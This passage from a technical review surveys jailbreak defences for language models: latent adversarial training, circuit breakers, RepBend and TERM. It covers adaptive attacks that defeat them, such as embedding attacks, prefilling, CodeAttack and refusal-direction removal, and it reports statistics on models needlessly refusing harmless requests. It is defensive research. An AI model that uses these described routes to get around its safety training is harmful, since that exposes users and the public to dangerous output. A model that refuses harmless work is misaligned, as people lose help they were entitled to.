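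Llama also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, 19.5% compared with 38.4% after targeted LAT, though the undefended model refused only 10.0%. The training data included other prompts from the same over-refusal benchmark, so the test was fairly similar to the training. The comparison did not include circuit breakers. Each alteration also still shifts the model's ordinary activations in a straight line, which may not reach every state a jailbreak can produce.

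### Low-rank defence: a cheaper search on a smaller model

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, from July 2026, keeps LAT's basic objective but uses less computation for both halves of it. It concerns language models used as text classifiers, for example to recognise spam, so its results don't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

The defence freezes the whole model and trains a small module that edits activations at one layer:

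$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* picks out a few directions in the activation *h*, and the module replaces the part of *h* along those directions with learned values, *Wh* + *b*. Editing only the final token works badly because later attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, which the attack has also altered. On Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, editing the last 20 tokens instead of only the last one reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

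The adversary searches for alterations on a smaller copy of the model, and training applies them to the full model. The method makes the copy by scoring each MLP neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, then deleting the quarter with the lowest scores. With this copy, GCG's success rate rose only from 26% to 33%. Deleting a random quarter instead raised it to 95%, because alterations found on that copy no longer worked on the full model.

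Together, the two changes reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT, but gave clearly weaker protection. On film-review classification with Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 2% with LAT and 15% with the modified method. On Qwen2.5 3B, attacks using random tokens succeeded 38% of the time with the modified method and 6% with LAT.

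### TERM: changing the computation without training

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not change the model's weights, but adjusts one layer while the model generates text. It monitors the *attention entropy* at that layer, which measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The entropy is zero when all the attention is on a single token and one when it is spread perfectly evenly.

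Prompts differ in how widely they spread attention, so TERM first records a baseline $H_{\text{base}}$ while the model reads the prompt. At each step *t* of the answer, it computes how far the current entropy exceeds that baseline by more than a small margin δ. It rescales this excess by its recent size and squashes it to a number $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. A running average $C_t$ then sets the multiplier $\omega_t$ for the layer's update:

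$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\, -1,\, 1), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,\Delta h$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the update the layer would normally add to the residual stream at the most recent tokens. With β = 2, a $C_t$ of 0.25 halves the update, 0.5 removes it, and a value close to 1 nearly reverses it. The method doesn't require anyone to specify a refusal direction or a safe region.

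On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM blocked an average of 97.0% of attacks across seven kinds. The undefended model blocked 38.1%, and AdaSteer, the best of seven other defences that act while the model runs, blocked 91.9%. TERM also lowered the over-refusal rate from 5.6% to 1.4%. The comparison did not include circuit breakers or LAT. Gains on other models varied widely, and on Qwen3 8B the share of blocked attacks rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

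Most of TERM's effect seems to come from reversal, although the method is described as damping. When Dang, Zhang and colleagues stopped the multiplier from falling below zero, TERM blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama, little more than with no defence. Without the prompt's own baseline, it still blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless requests. They chose the layer by how well entropy there separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, which differ in many ways besides harmfulness. They left attacks designed to evade the method for future work.

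### What each method changes

| Method | What it alters | Where | Do weights change? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | Activations on the request, during training | Several layers | Yes | A refusal |
| Rerouting | Direction of activations on harmful text | Layers 10 and 20 | Added adapter | Anywhere perpendicular to the old direction |
| RepBend | Distance and mutual similarity of harmful activations | Layer 20 upwards | Added adapter | Far from the old place, and close together |
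| Triplet loss | Distances between old, new, harmful and harmless activations | Layers 20 to 31 | Added adapter | A shared region away from harmless text |
| ReFAT | The refusal direction, during training | All layers | Added adapter | A refusal |
| Target-free LAT | Activations, along 64 learned directions during training | Layer 10, with effects measured at layer 20 | Added adapter | A refusal |
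| Low-rank defence | Activations on the last tokens | One early or middle layer | Small added module | The correct label |
| TERM | Size and sign of a layer's own update, as the model writes | One layer, chosen for each model | No | None |

Some of these choices give researchers less to search through when they try to explain a defended model. The low-rank defence confines its changes to one layer and a few directions, and TERM has a control signal that a developer can log at every token, though Dang, Zhang and colleagues stress that the signal is not a label of harmfulness. RepBend and the triplet loss at least specify that harmful activations should end up together, and ReFAT starts with a direction that researchers have already tested for its effect on refusal. But ReFAT trains the model to refuse when that direction is missing, so the defended model must also use something else, which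 the loss doesn't identify. It is unclear whether a smaller intervention or a more meaningful starting point makes it easier to explain what the defended model has learned.

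## How well does the robustness hold up, and what does it cost?

Most of the success rates in the original papers come from running a standard list of attacks on a finished model. When later researchers adapted their attacks to circuit breakers, they got harmful answers to every test request. Others found that the defended models refuse far more harmless requests than the original tests suggested. They also had mixed results when they repeated the training on newer models.

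### Why a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence

Let *s*(*a*) be the share of harmful requests for which attack *a* gets a harmful answer from some model. A benchmark with a fixed set *A* of attacks reports an average, but an attacker will use whatever works best:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{\text{all attacks}}s(a)$$

For Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the attacks tested succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, and the strongest of them succeeded 9.6% of the time. Neither number puts an upper limit on the success rate of the strongest possible attack, which is what matters for security.

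An attacker needs only one success, so repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.962²⁰, or about 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that evaluations of language model defences have ignored these problems. Published attacks worked against earlier models, and the developers of a new defence have usually seen them. Computer security researchers, however, conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences under those assumptions, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations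 had reported success rates near zero. One of the defences was Meta SecAlign, which trains models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the data they process. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in its original evaluation and 96% of the time in theirs.

Even surviving an adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defense is robust, because a stronger attack may still break it. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' test scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

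### Circuit breakers against adaptive attackers

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that an attacker who can set the model's input vectors directly succeeded 100% of the time against both released circuit-breaker models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported the same success rate on *HarmBench* requests for an adaptive attacker who works through the text of the prompt.

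The attack in the first result requires access that only someone running their own copy of a model has, and it also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. An attacker who can choose any input vectors is likely to succeed. Schwinn and Geisler therefore recommend such attacks as a sanity check on evaluations, since a low reported success rate probably means the attack was too weak. The second result is more damaging because ordinary users control the prompt.

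Neither result measures how much harder circuit breakers make an attacker's job. Nasr and colleagues say they were asking whether a defence could be broken, regardless of effort. In an online discussion of circuit breakers, one commenter said that even a fourfold increase in the attempts needed per success would be a very strong result. That seems reasonable for a company that can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, but it is much less reassuring for an open model, which an attacker can test in private for as long as they like.

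Nasr and colleagues' explanation for the failure doesn't fit circuit breakers very well. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks and then fail against new ones, but Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers without attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues add that the only adversarial training known to give meaningful robustness searches for new attacks during training, and that it protects only against the kind of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training runs such a search over activations, but it was not among the 12 defences they tested.

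Some evidence shows how LAT handles unfamiliar attacks, though not adaptive ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested several defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Prefilling succeeded less than 1% of the time against either LAT or circuit breakers. But CodeAttack, which exploits weak safety training on computer code, succeeded 49.2% of the time against LAT and 45.7% against circuit breakers, compared with 87.1% against the original model.

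Xie and colleagues' own defence, DeepRefusal, trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed at random layers and tokens. It reduced CodeAttack's success rate to 0.2% on Llama 3 but only to 73.5% on Mistral, where circuit breakers reduced it to 15.4%. The ranking of defences may therefore differ from one model to another.

### Refusing harmless requests

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. Estimates of over-refusal for circuit breakers differ greatly, mainly because they come from two very different sets of requests.

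Zou and colleagues tested the models on 500 non-toxic English requests from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a set of a million real conversations collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their chats. Llama 3 refused 11 of the requests (2.2%) without circuit breakers and 31 (6.2%) with them. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and, for the circuit-breaker models, also measured how improbable the output text was, which helps to catch gibberish.

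*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) consists of requests that sound harmful but aren't. A typical one comes from a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui and colleagues argue that random real requests rarely provoke a refusal, because over-refusal mostly happens near the boundary between harmless and harmful. To produce borderline requests in bulk, they had a language model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of those are actually harmful, far too few to explain the refusal rates below.

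Soon after the release of circuit breakers, outside testers tried the defended Llama 3 on a sample from OR-Bench. One of them, who posts as tbenthompson, later also used 200 requests from WildChat. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | WildChat, Zou and colleagues | WildChat, tbenthompson | OR-Bench, tbenthompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 5.5 | 4 |
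| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 6.2 | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two WildChat columns roughly agree, so the results differ mainly because of the requests tested. On WildChat, the model defended with circuit breakers refuses less often than Claude 3 Opus, but on OR-Bench it refuses more than four times as often. It refused more than a third of the OR-Bench sample even though it had been trained to respond normally to the 250 similar handwritten requests in XSTest, which was part of the retain set.

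One commenter suggested that developers might care more about requests like those in WildChat, since those are what users actually send. tbenthompson read the WildChat requests that any of the five models had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. The Claude models declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the grader sometimes counted an ordinary answer as a refusal. But circuit breakers had made Llama 3 more likely to refuse harmless requests. When asked for two websites with free ebooks, the original model recommended Project Gutenberg, while the model with circuit breakers refused.

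tbenthompson preferred OR-Bench because it concentrates on the requests that a defence is likely to affect, and suspected that the defended model was reacting to individual words. It refused a request for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law", for instance. Another commenter replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also correctly refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words, and harmful requests in French.

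A third commenter asked whether it was a flaw to refuse a suspiciously worded request, such as one for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". tbenthompson replied that a developer has to decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and, separately, make it hard to push the model across that line. Moving the line is the easiest way to make a model look harder to attack. tbenthompson therefore found the robustness gains less impressive once it was clear how far the line had moved, though the same post called circuit breakers "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

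WildChat estimates how often an average user will meet a needless refusal, but it reveals little about people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as nurses asking about overdoses. If one request in a hundred resembled those in OR-Bench, a rise in refusals from 4% to 38.5% on those requests would add only about a third of a percentage point to the overall rate, or fewer than two refusals in a sample of 500. OR-Bench seems better for judging a defence against jailbreaks, because it can distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that has simply become more cautious. Zou and colleagues matched circuit breakers and probes for over-refusal on WildChat, where borderline requests are rare, so their comparison might come out differently on OR-Bench.

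Models trained with LAT also refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 100 requests from XSTest and 100 from OR-Bench, counting gibberish as refusal. The model refused 28.5% of them after LAT, 16.5% with circuit breakers, and 39.5% after ordinary refusal training on Xie and colleagues' data. They give no figure for the undefended model, and the circuit-breaker figure may be too low because the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest. Sheshadri and colleagues found a much lower refusal rate for LAT, 0.2%, on their own requests, none of which the original Llama 3 had refused.

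Over-refusal also occurs in models that weren't trained on their activations. Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 ordinary chat models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Developers may be able to reduce over-refusal separately. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a correction, applied while the finished model is running, that adjusts the activations for harmless requests that look harmful. It markedly reduced over-refusal without lowering the model's scores on two tests of general ability.

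### Repeating the training on newer models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* trained both defences on four models that the original papers had not used. It trained the circuit breakers for 500 steps instead of the original paper's 150, because these models took longer to reroute in preliminary runs.

The table shows the results without a defence, with circuit breakers (CB) and with LAT. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongReject score over 12 kinds of jailbreak, so higher is safer. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, such as to use a required format.

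| Model | Safety: none / CB / LAT | IFEval: none / CB / LAT | MMLU: none / CB / LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 83.2 / 91.3 | 65.7 / 46.3 / 44.6 | 56.8 / 56.5 / 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 87.4 / 99.3 | 81.1 / 35.0 / 25.7 | 72.3 / 72.0 / 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 74.3 / 99.8 | 84.5 / 85.3 / 17.4 | 68.2 / 68.4 / 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 86.2 / 79.5 | 80.2 / 77.0 / 76.5 | 74.3 / 73.1 / 72.7 |

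The results vary a great deal by model and defence. On Qwen, both defences gave substantial protection with little loss of capability. On Gemma 2 9B, both badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, but MMLU scores barely fell. This matters because MMLU is one of the main tests the original papers used to show that the defences did little harm to capabilities. On Llama 3.1, LAT made the model almost perfectly safe against these attacks but nearly useless on IFEval, while circuit breakers did no measurable damage but gave little protection.

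These results come from one team's versions of the defences, and different settings might have worked better. Circuit breakers had done very well on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, so the poor result on the newer model could be due to the settings as much as the method. A developer who adopts either defence will probably need to tune it again for each model.

The study's fluency scores are easy to misread because it measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are meant to produce gibberish. They scored close to zero on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1, replies stayed 99.4% fluent, which suggests the circuit breaker was seldom triggered. That would also explain the small gain in safety on that model.

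### Graders and single-turn tests

Automatic graders can make a defence look worse than it is by counting failed attacks as successes. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongReject, a grader designed specifically to avoid this mistake, yet they estimated that in some cases most of their recorded successes were really failures. Their defended models may therefore be more robust than their figures suggest. The error may also differ between defences, since a grader that judges answers mainly by their openings underestimates the robustness of circuit breakers in particular.

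Graders also miss successes. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of the *HarmBench* grader's verdicts by hand and found one false success among 20 random answers from each model, and three missed successes among 20 answers graded as failures. An attack that uses a grader's score as feedback may also end up fooling the grader without getting any useful information from the model. Nasr and colleagues warn about this and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

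Most of the tests also stop after a single exchange. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations, and Sheshadri and colleagues even used a single-turn version of MT-Bench, their test of ordinary answers. In a longer conversation, a person can approach a harmful subject gradually, and each reply may look less like the harmful texts in the training data than one complete answer would. Success rates from single-turn tests don't measure how well either defence works against this approach.

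### Which models have these defences?

The evidence comes mostly from small open models. The language models that Zou and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues trained all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the later studies in this section that name their models used ones with 2 to 9 billion. Both methods have become standard points of comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which is about making open models resist tampering, uses circuit breakers as a baseline, both alone and combined with LAT. It cites earlier benchmarking in which circuit breakers were the best available method for resisting tampering.

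Gray Swan's commercial model Cygnet includes circuit breakers, but it is also small. These experiments don't show how well either method works on a frontier model, or whether any publicly available frontier model was trained with either. Nearly all state-of-the-art models receive some adversarial training, but that training may alter only the text of the prompts, so we can't infer that it includes either method.

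## What has been found inside models defended this way?

Researchers have looked inside these models only a few times, mostly in short analyses in papers on other topics. They compared activations before and after training, removed directions from the activations, and checked which next token was most likely at each layer. These experiments show when a defence takes effect and some of what it changes, but none traces how a defended model detects harm.

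### When a circuit breaker takes effect

Zou and colleagues gave the same text to a model with circuit breakers and to the same model without them. The text was the start of a harmful answer, such as "Here is how to synthesize meth: 1. Start with", which the model then had to continue. At each token, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations, and the length of each. They tried two openings on Llama 3 8B and three on Mistral 7B.

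In four of the five cases, the activations began to change sharply while the model was still processing the prefilled words. The change started at layer 10, the lower of the two layers where training had applied the rerouting loss. The adapters begin at the first layer, so the change could have started at a lower layer. Still, the result mostly confirms that the training achieved what its loss rewards.

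The lengths of the activations are more informative, because the rerouting loss ignores them. Activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect. In the earlier two-number example, moving (3, 4) to either (−4, 3) or (−40, 30) brought the loss to zero, and the changes in the real models seem to have been closer to the second.

The residual stream vector's extra length might help explain why the answer becomes incoherent. Each layer adds an update to this vector, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by about 11 degrees if the vector has length 5, but by only about 1 degree if it has length 50. If the later layers' updates don't grow in proportion, those layers can do little to turn the vector towards a sensible next word. The measurements don't test this explanation.

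The pattern also varied between examples. When the opening was about making a bomb, the activations grew much longer at layer 20 but not at layer 10. When the researchers spelled the drug's name "m-e-t-h" in the opening they gave to Mistral, the circuit breaker took effect only after the model had started writing. The cosines then fell slightly while the activations in later layers became far longer, so most of the visible change was in a quantity that the training had not targeted. Zou and colleagues say that when a model is under attack, circuit breakers often take effect only after it has started writing.

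The measurements show that the circuit breaker has activated, but not what triggered it. Recognition may depend partly on wording, since the hyphens delayed the response to otherwise identical text. But this is a single pair of examples, and the model may just have needed a few more tokens to identify the word. All five cases were also harmful openings that triggered the defence. It would be more informative to compare them with harmless chemistry, or with successful jailbreaks such as those PAIR produced against the defended Mistral.

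*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that jailbreaks which defeat circuit breakers can also hide harmful content from separate monitors of the activations. This fits the idea that circuit breakers rely on an implicit harm detector that can miss cases. The adapter would disrupt an answer only if it picked up some sign of harm in the activations, so successful jailbreaks and needless refusals would be the same detector's false negatives and false positives. This is plausible, but no one appears to have located such a detector inside a defended model.

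### What latent adversarial training does to refusal

Abbas and colleagues asked whether LAT changes how a model represents refusal. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one trained further with altered embeddings, and one trained further with altered activations at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' original, untargeted LAT, so the findings may not apply to the targeted version that did well against jailbreaks.

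The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones, such as a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities and a request for three tips for staying healthy. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the harmless request from those for the harmful one to get a difference vector. They then used *singular value decomposition* to find how many directions are needed to describe these vectors.

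The method first finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length. It then finds the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each direction is called a component. Suppose two difference vectors equal (3, 1) and two equal (3, −1). Their total squared length is 40. The horizontal direction accounts for 4 × 9 = 36 of this, or 90%, and the vertical direction for the other 10%. One number per vector would therefore describe this set quite well.

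The table shows the shares for the three models. The last column shows, with 95% confidence intervals, how often each model still refused harmful requests after the researchers removed its own refusal direction.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Both | Refusals left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% | 20.4% (16.9 to 23.9) |
| Trained under altered embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% | 38.1% (33.9 to 42.3) |
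| Trained with LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% | 16.9% (13.7 to 20.1) |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates the representation of refusal. The first two components together do account for more of the differences after LAT, but most of the increase is in the second. The first component is about ten times as large as the second in the released model, and less than three times as large after LAT. A single direction therefore dominates the differences less than before, even though they fit into fewer dimensions overall.

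Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what either component represents. A request for an exploit and a request for health tips differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness, and the difference vectors include all three differences. The removal test doesn't settle the question, because it removed the average difference and did not test the second component separately.

The refusal rates come from 520 harmful requests. After removal, the embedding-trained model still refused 198 of them, the released model 106 and the LAT model 88, so embedding training has a clear advantage. Abbas and colleagues also describe the LAT model as more vulnerable than the released one, but that rests on a difference of 18 requests, and the two confidence intervals overlap. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the difference is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from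 about −1.3 to 8.2, so the data are compatible with no difference. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs, because there is only one model per method.

When each model is tested with its own refusal direction, the result also depends on both how effective that direction is at reducing refusals and how well the model withstands it. The direction from the LAT model caused the largest drop in refusals in all three models. When the researchers used the same direction on every model, the LAT model held up slightly better than the others, though they don't consider this definitive. LAT may therefore have made the refusal direction easier to measure accurately without making refusal any weaker. An attacker could exploit this by training a copy of an open model with LAT, extracting the direction, and using it on the original.

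Refusal seems to have stayed in the same part of the network after LAT, since removing the direction worked best at layer 14 in all three models. In the LAT model, however, removing it at layers 2 to 4 produced an unusual number of invalid responses. The training altered layer 4, which might explain the problem there, but Abbas and colleagues have no explanation for layers 2 and 3.

A later study, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), tested targeted LAT on four models and found that it does make them less dependent on the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong removed a direction computed from average activations in the usual way, and separately one found by a gradient search for the vector with the most control over refusal. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers, with the result for the average-based direction first.

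| Model | Original | Embedding training | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 0.0% / 3.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 13.5% | 51.5% / 23.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 25.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

The LAT models did better than the originals in every case. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, which used a different form of LAT and counted refusals instead of harmful answers. A model that produces gibberish after the intervention does badly when refusals are counted but well when harmful answers are counted.

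LAT helped some models much more than others. After LAT, Gemma 2 9B hardly depended on either direction to refuse, but removing the average-based direction still led Llama 3 to give harmful answers to about half the requests. Yu and colleagues had found a similar figure, 45.0%, for the LAT version of Llama 3. Both studies also found that embedding training generally protected refusal better than LAT did, except in Gemma 2 9B. This is another reason to doubt that the protection comes from altering activations deep in the network.

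### A model with ten refusal directions

Coalson and Hong also analysed a defence of their own, which extends ReFAT's idea of training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing by doing so over several rounds. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with those from all earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, they had ten directions to test.

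They first added each of the ten directions separately to the model's activations on 200 harmless requests. Five of them reduced the share of requests the model answered to below 80%, and three of those five reduced it to below 10%. Several directions can therefore each cause refusal on their own.

They then removed directions while the model handled 200 harmful requests. Removing all ten raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training had removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on older ones. Removing all ten directions from that model raised the share to 97%.

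This is good evidence that the full method gives the model backup ways to refuse. It also shows that the ten directions don't explain the defence, because something else must produce the refusals that remain when all ten are removed. The last five directions were barely active on any of the prompts tested. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear computations, which a search for single directions would miss. Their gradient search also found a direction whose removal led to harmful answers 17% of the time, more often than removing all ten training directions together did. They say they don't have a complete account of why the method works.

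The backups also protect only refusal. When Coalson and Hong prefilled between 5 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the same model completed it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. In Zou and colleagues' tests, prefilling succeeded only 3.3% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The set-ups differ, but the gap is so large that the two defences probably change quite different parts of the model's behaviour.

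### Reading predictions from the layers

Yousefpour and colleagues examined RepBend, their variant of circuit breakers, with the *logit lens*. This tool takes the final matrix, which normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token, and applies it to the activation at an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The researchers also recorded the entropy of each prediction, which is low when the model gives one token most of the probability.

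The original Llama 3 8B complied with two harmful requests, one for a deceptive email and one for an article linking immigration from Mexico to crime. Its predictions for the email became much more confident in the later layers. The RepBend model refused both requests with high confidence. When it was forced to begin complying, its predictions near the last layers became uncertain, which fits the random tokens it then wrote.

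For comparison, they forced the original model to begin the article with a refusal, and it continued the refusal. An unwanted opening therefore doesn't normally make a model produce random tokens. Forcing the RepBend model to continue a harmless email would be a closer comparison, because it would test whether the disruption depends on the harmful content.

The logit lens shows only what the final matrix can decode. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the matrix uses the first as the score for "Sure" and the second as the score for "Sorry". The activation (2, 0, 0) then gives "Sure" a probability of 88%. The activation (0, 0, 5) gives each word 50%, the most uncertain prediction possible, but a later layer could still use the third number. So the RepBend model's uncertain predictions show that it has no clear next word, but its activations could still contain the harmful content.

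The tool also doesn't show which words in the request caused the disruption, or which parts of the network carried it out. Yousefpour and colleagues take the results as support for training layers 20 and above, because the next token takes shape there. But this is also true of the original model, so it doesn't show where the defended model detects harm.

Random output is also rare in ordinary use. On Llama 3, only 3 of 320 *HarmBench* prompts produced it. The RepBend model usually refuses, and the analysis of forced openings describes what happens when refusal has already failed. Yousefpour and colleagues saw more garbled text from Mistral. They suggest that Mistral was less safe to begin with, so the training had to change its activations more.

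They also compared activations on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. RepBend increased the average distance between the two groups, especially in the later layers, and they tentatively suggest that this helps the model tell the groups apart. The distance is weak evidence for this, because RepBend's loss rewards moving activations on harmful answers far from where they were, and because the groups are no easier to separate if the spread within each grows in proportion to the gap between them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also increased, which is better evidence because it depends on how much the two distributions overlap.

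Other defences may have the opposite effect. Abbas and colleagues plotted activations at four layers along their two main directions of variation, and found that LAT seemed to make harmful and harmless requests harder to separate. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't conflict, but evidently not all of these defences produce a wide gap between harmful and harmless activations.

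### Features and circuits

No published study appears to have used sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing to explain a model defended with LAT or circuit breakers. Researchers have studied ordinary chat models at this level of detail. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that cause refusal, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deleted small sets of weights to find the ones that harmful answers depend on. It is still unknown which of the roughly twenty layers with circuit-breaker adapters respond to harmful text, or whether they respond to the same features that ordinary refusal uses.

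## Why does the training rarely produce an explanation people can read?

The studies of defended models describe changes in the activations, but none explains how a model recognises harm. One reason is that few people have looked. The training also makes an explanation hard to find, because it specifies how activations should change or what the model should output, and many computations could satisfy either requirement.

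### The loss specifies a place, not a computation

In Llama 3 8B, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Rerouting changes the activation on harmful text until it is perpendicular to its old value. This fixes only the cosine between the two, so the new activation can point anywhere in the remaining 4,095 dimensions. Unrelated vectors of this size are nearly perpendicular anyway, since the cosine of two random ones averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine near zero therefore shows that the new activation doesn't resemble the old one, but gives almost no information about what it does resemble.

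Nor does a perpendicular activation have to lose the harmful content. Take the 4,096 numbers in pairs and replace each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). Because

$$(a, b)\cdot(-b, a) = -ab + ab = 0,$$

every activation becomes perpendicular to its old value, and the rerouting loss falls to zero. But this change is only a rotation, so it destroys nothing, and reversing it brings back the original activation exactly. Circuit breakers probably don't learn anything so tidy. The example just proves that a model can reach a perfect rerouting loss while keeping all the information it had. The upper layers, which have no adapters, would probably still write nonsense, because they couldn't read the rotated version.

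The loss doesn't determine which way an activation should start to move. When training begins, the original and adapted models are identical, so the cosine similarity between their activations is at its maximum and its slope is zero. Turning an activation by one degree in any direction lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.99985. Something outside the formula, probably rounding error, has to cause the first change, and after that the result depends on which changes the adapter can produce most easily.

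Two training runs could therefore learn different solutions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this with a much simpler kind of training. They trained a single vector that, when added to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B, made the model treat a meaningless code name as a particular Python function. Five runs on the same task with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions. If circuit breakers vary as much, an explanation of one defended model might not apply to another trained with the same code.

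Still, the two losses together do imply something about the computation. Let *h* be the old activation on harmful text and *v* the change that the adapter makes to it. For the new activation to be perpendicular to the old one,

$$h\cdot(h+v) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\cdot v = -\|h\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|v\| \ge \|h\|.$$

On harmful text, the adapter has to change the activation by at least the activation's own length. The same change on harmless text would make the retain loss very large, so a model that does well on both losses must have learned some kind of detector that separates the two kinds of text. The loss formula doesn't determine whether that detector responds to dangerous content, alarming words or the style of the training examples.

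### Twenty-one layers change at once

Zou and colleagues put adapters on all the linear layers, meaning the large weight matrices, in layers 0 to 20 of the network. An adapter of inner width *r* on a matrix with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has *r*(*m* + *n*) weights. With a width of 16, a common choice, the count for Llama 3 8B is:

| Where the adapters are | Size of each matrix | Adapter weights |
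|---|---|---|
| Attention: two matrices | 4,096 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Attention: two smaller matrices | 4,096 × 1,024 | 163,840 |
| MLP: three matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 884,736 |
| One layer in total | | 1,310,720 |
| **Layers 0 to 20** | | **27,525,120** |

These 27.5 million weights are about a third of one percent of the model's 8 billion. Their number matters less for understanding the adapter than whether it divides into parts that each do something recognisable. People don't need to read weights one at a time, and they can label a refusal direction without knowing what any of its 4,096 numbers means.

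The obvious parts to try are the 16 numbers in the middle of each adapter, between the matrix *A* that reads the activation and the matrix *B* that writes the change. But these numbers have no fixed meaning. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix *M*,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

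so infinitely many adapters have different inner numbers and exactly the same effect. Suppose an adapter computes two inner numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and uses them to add the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ in those proportions. Then

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 = (a_1 + a_2)\,\tfrac{b_1 + b_2}{2} + (a_1 - a_2)\,\tfrac{b_1 - b_2}{2}.$$

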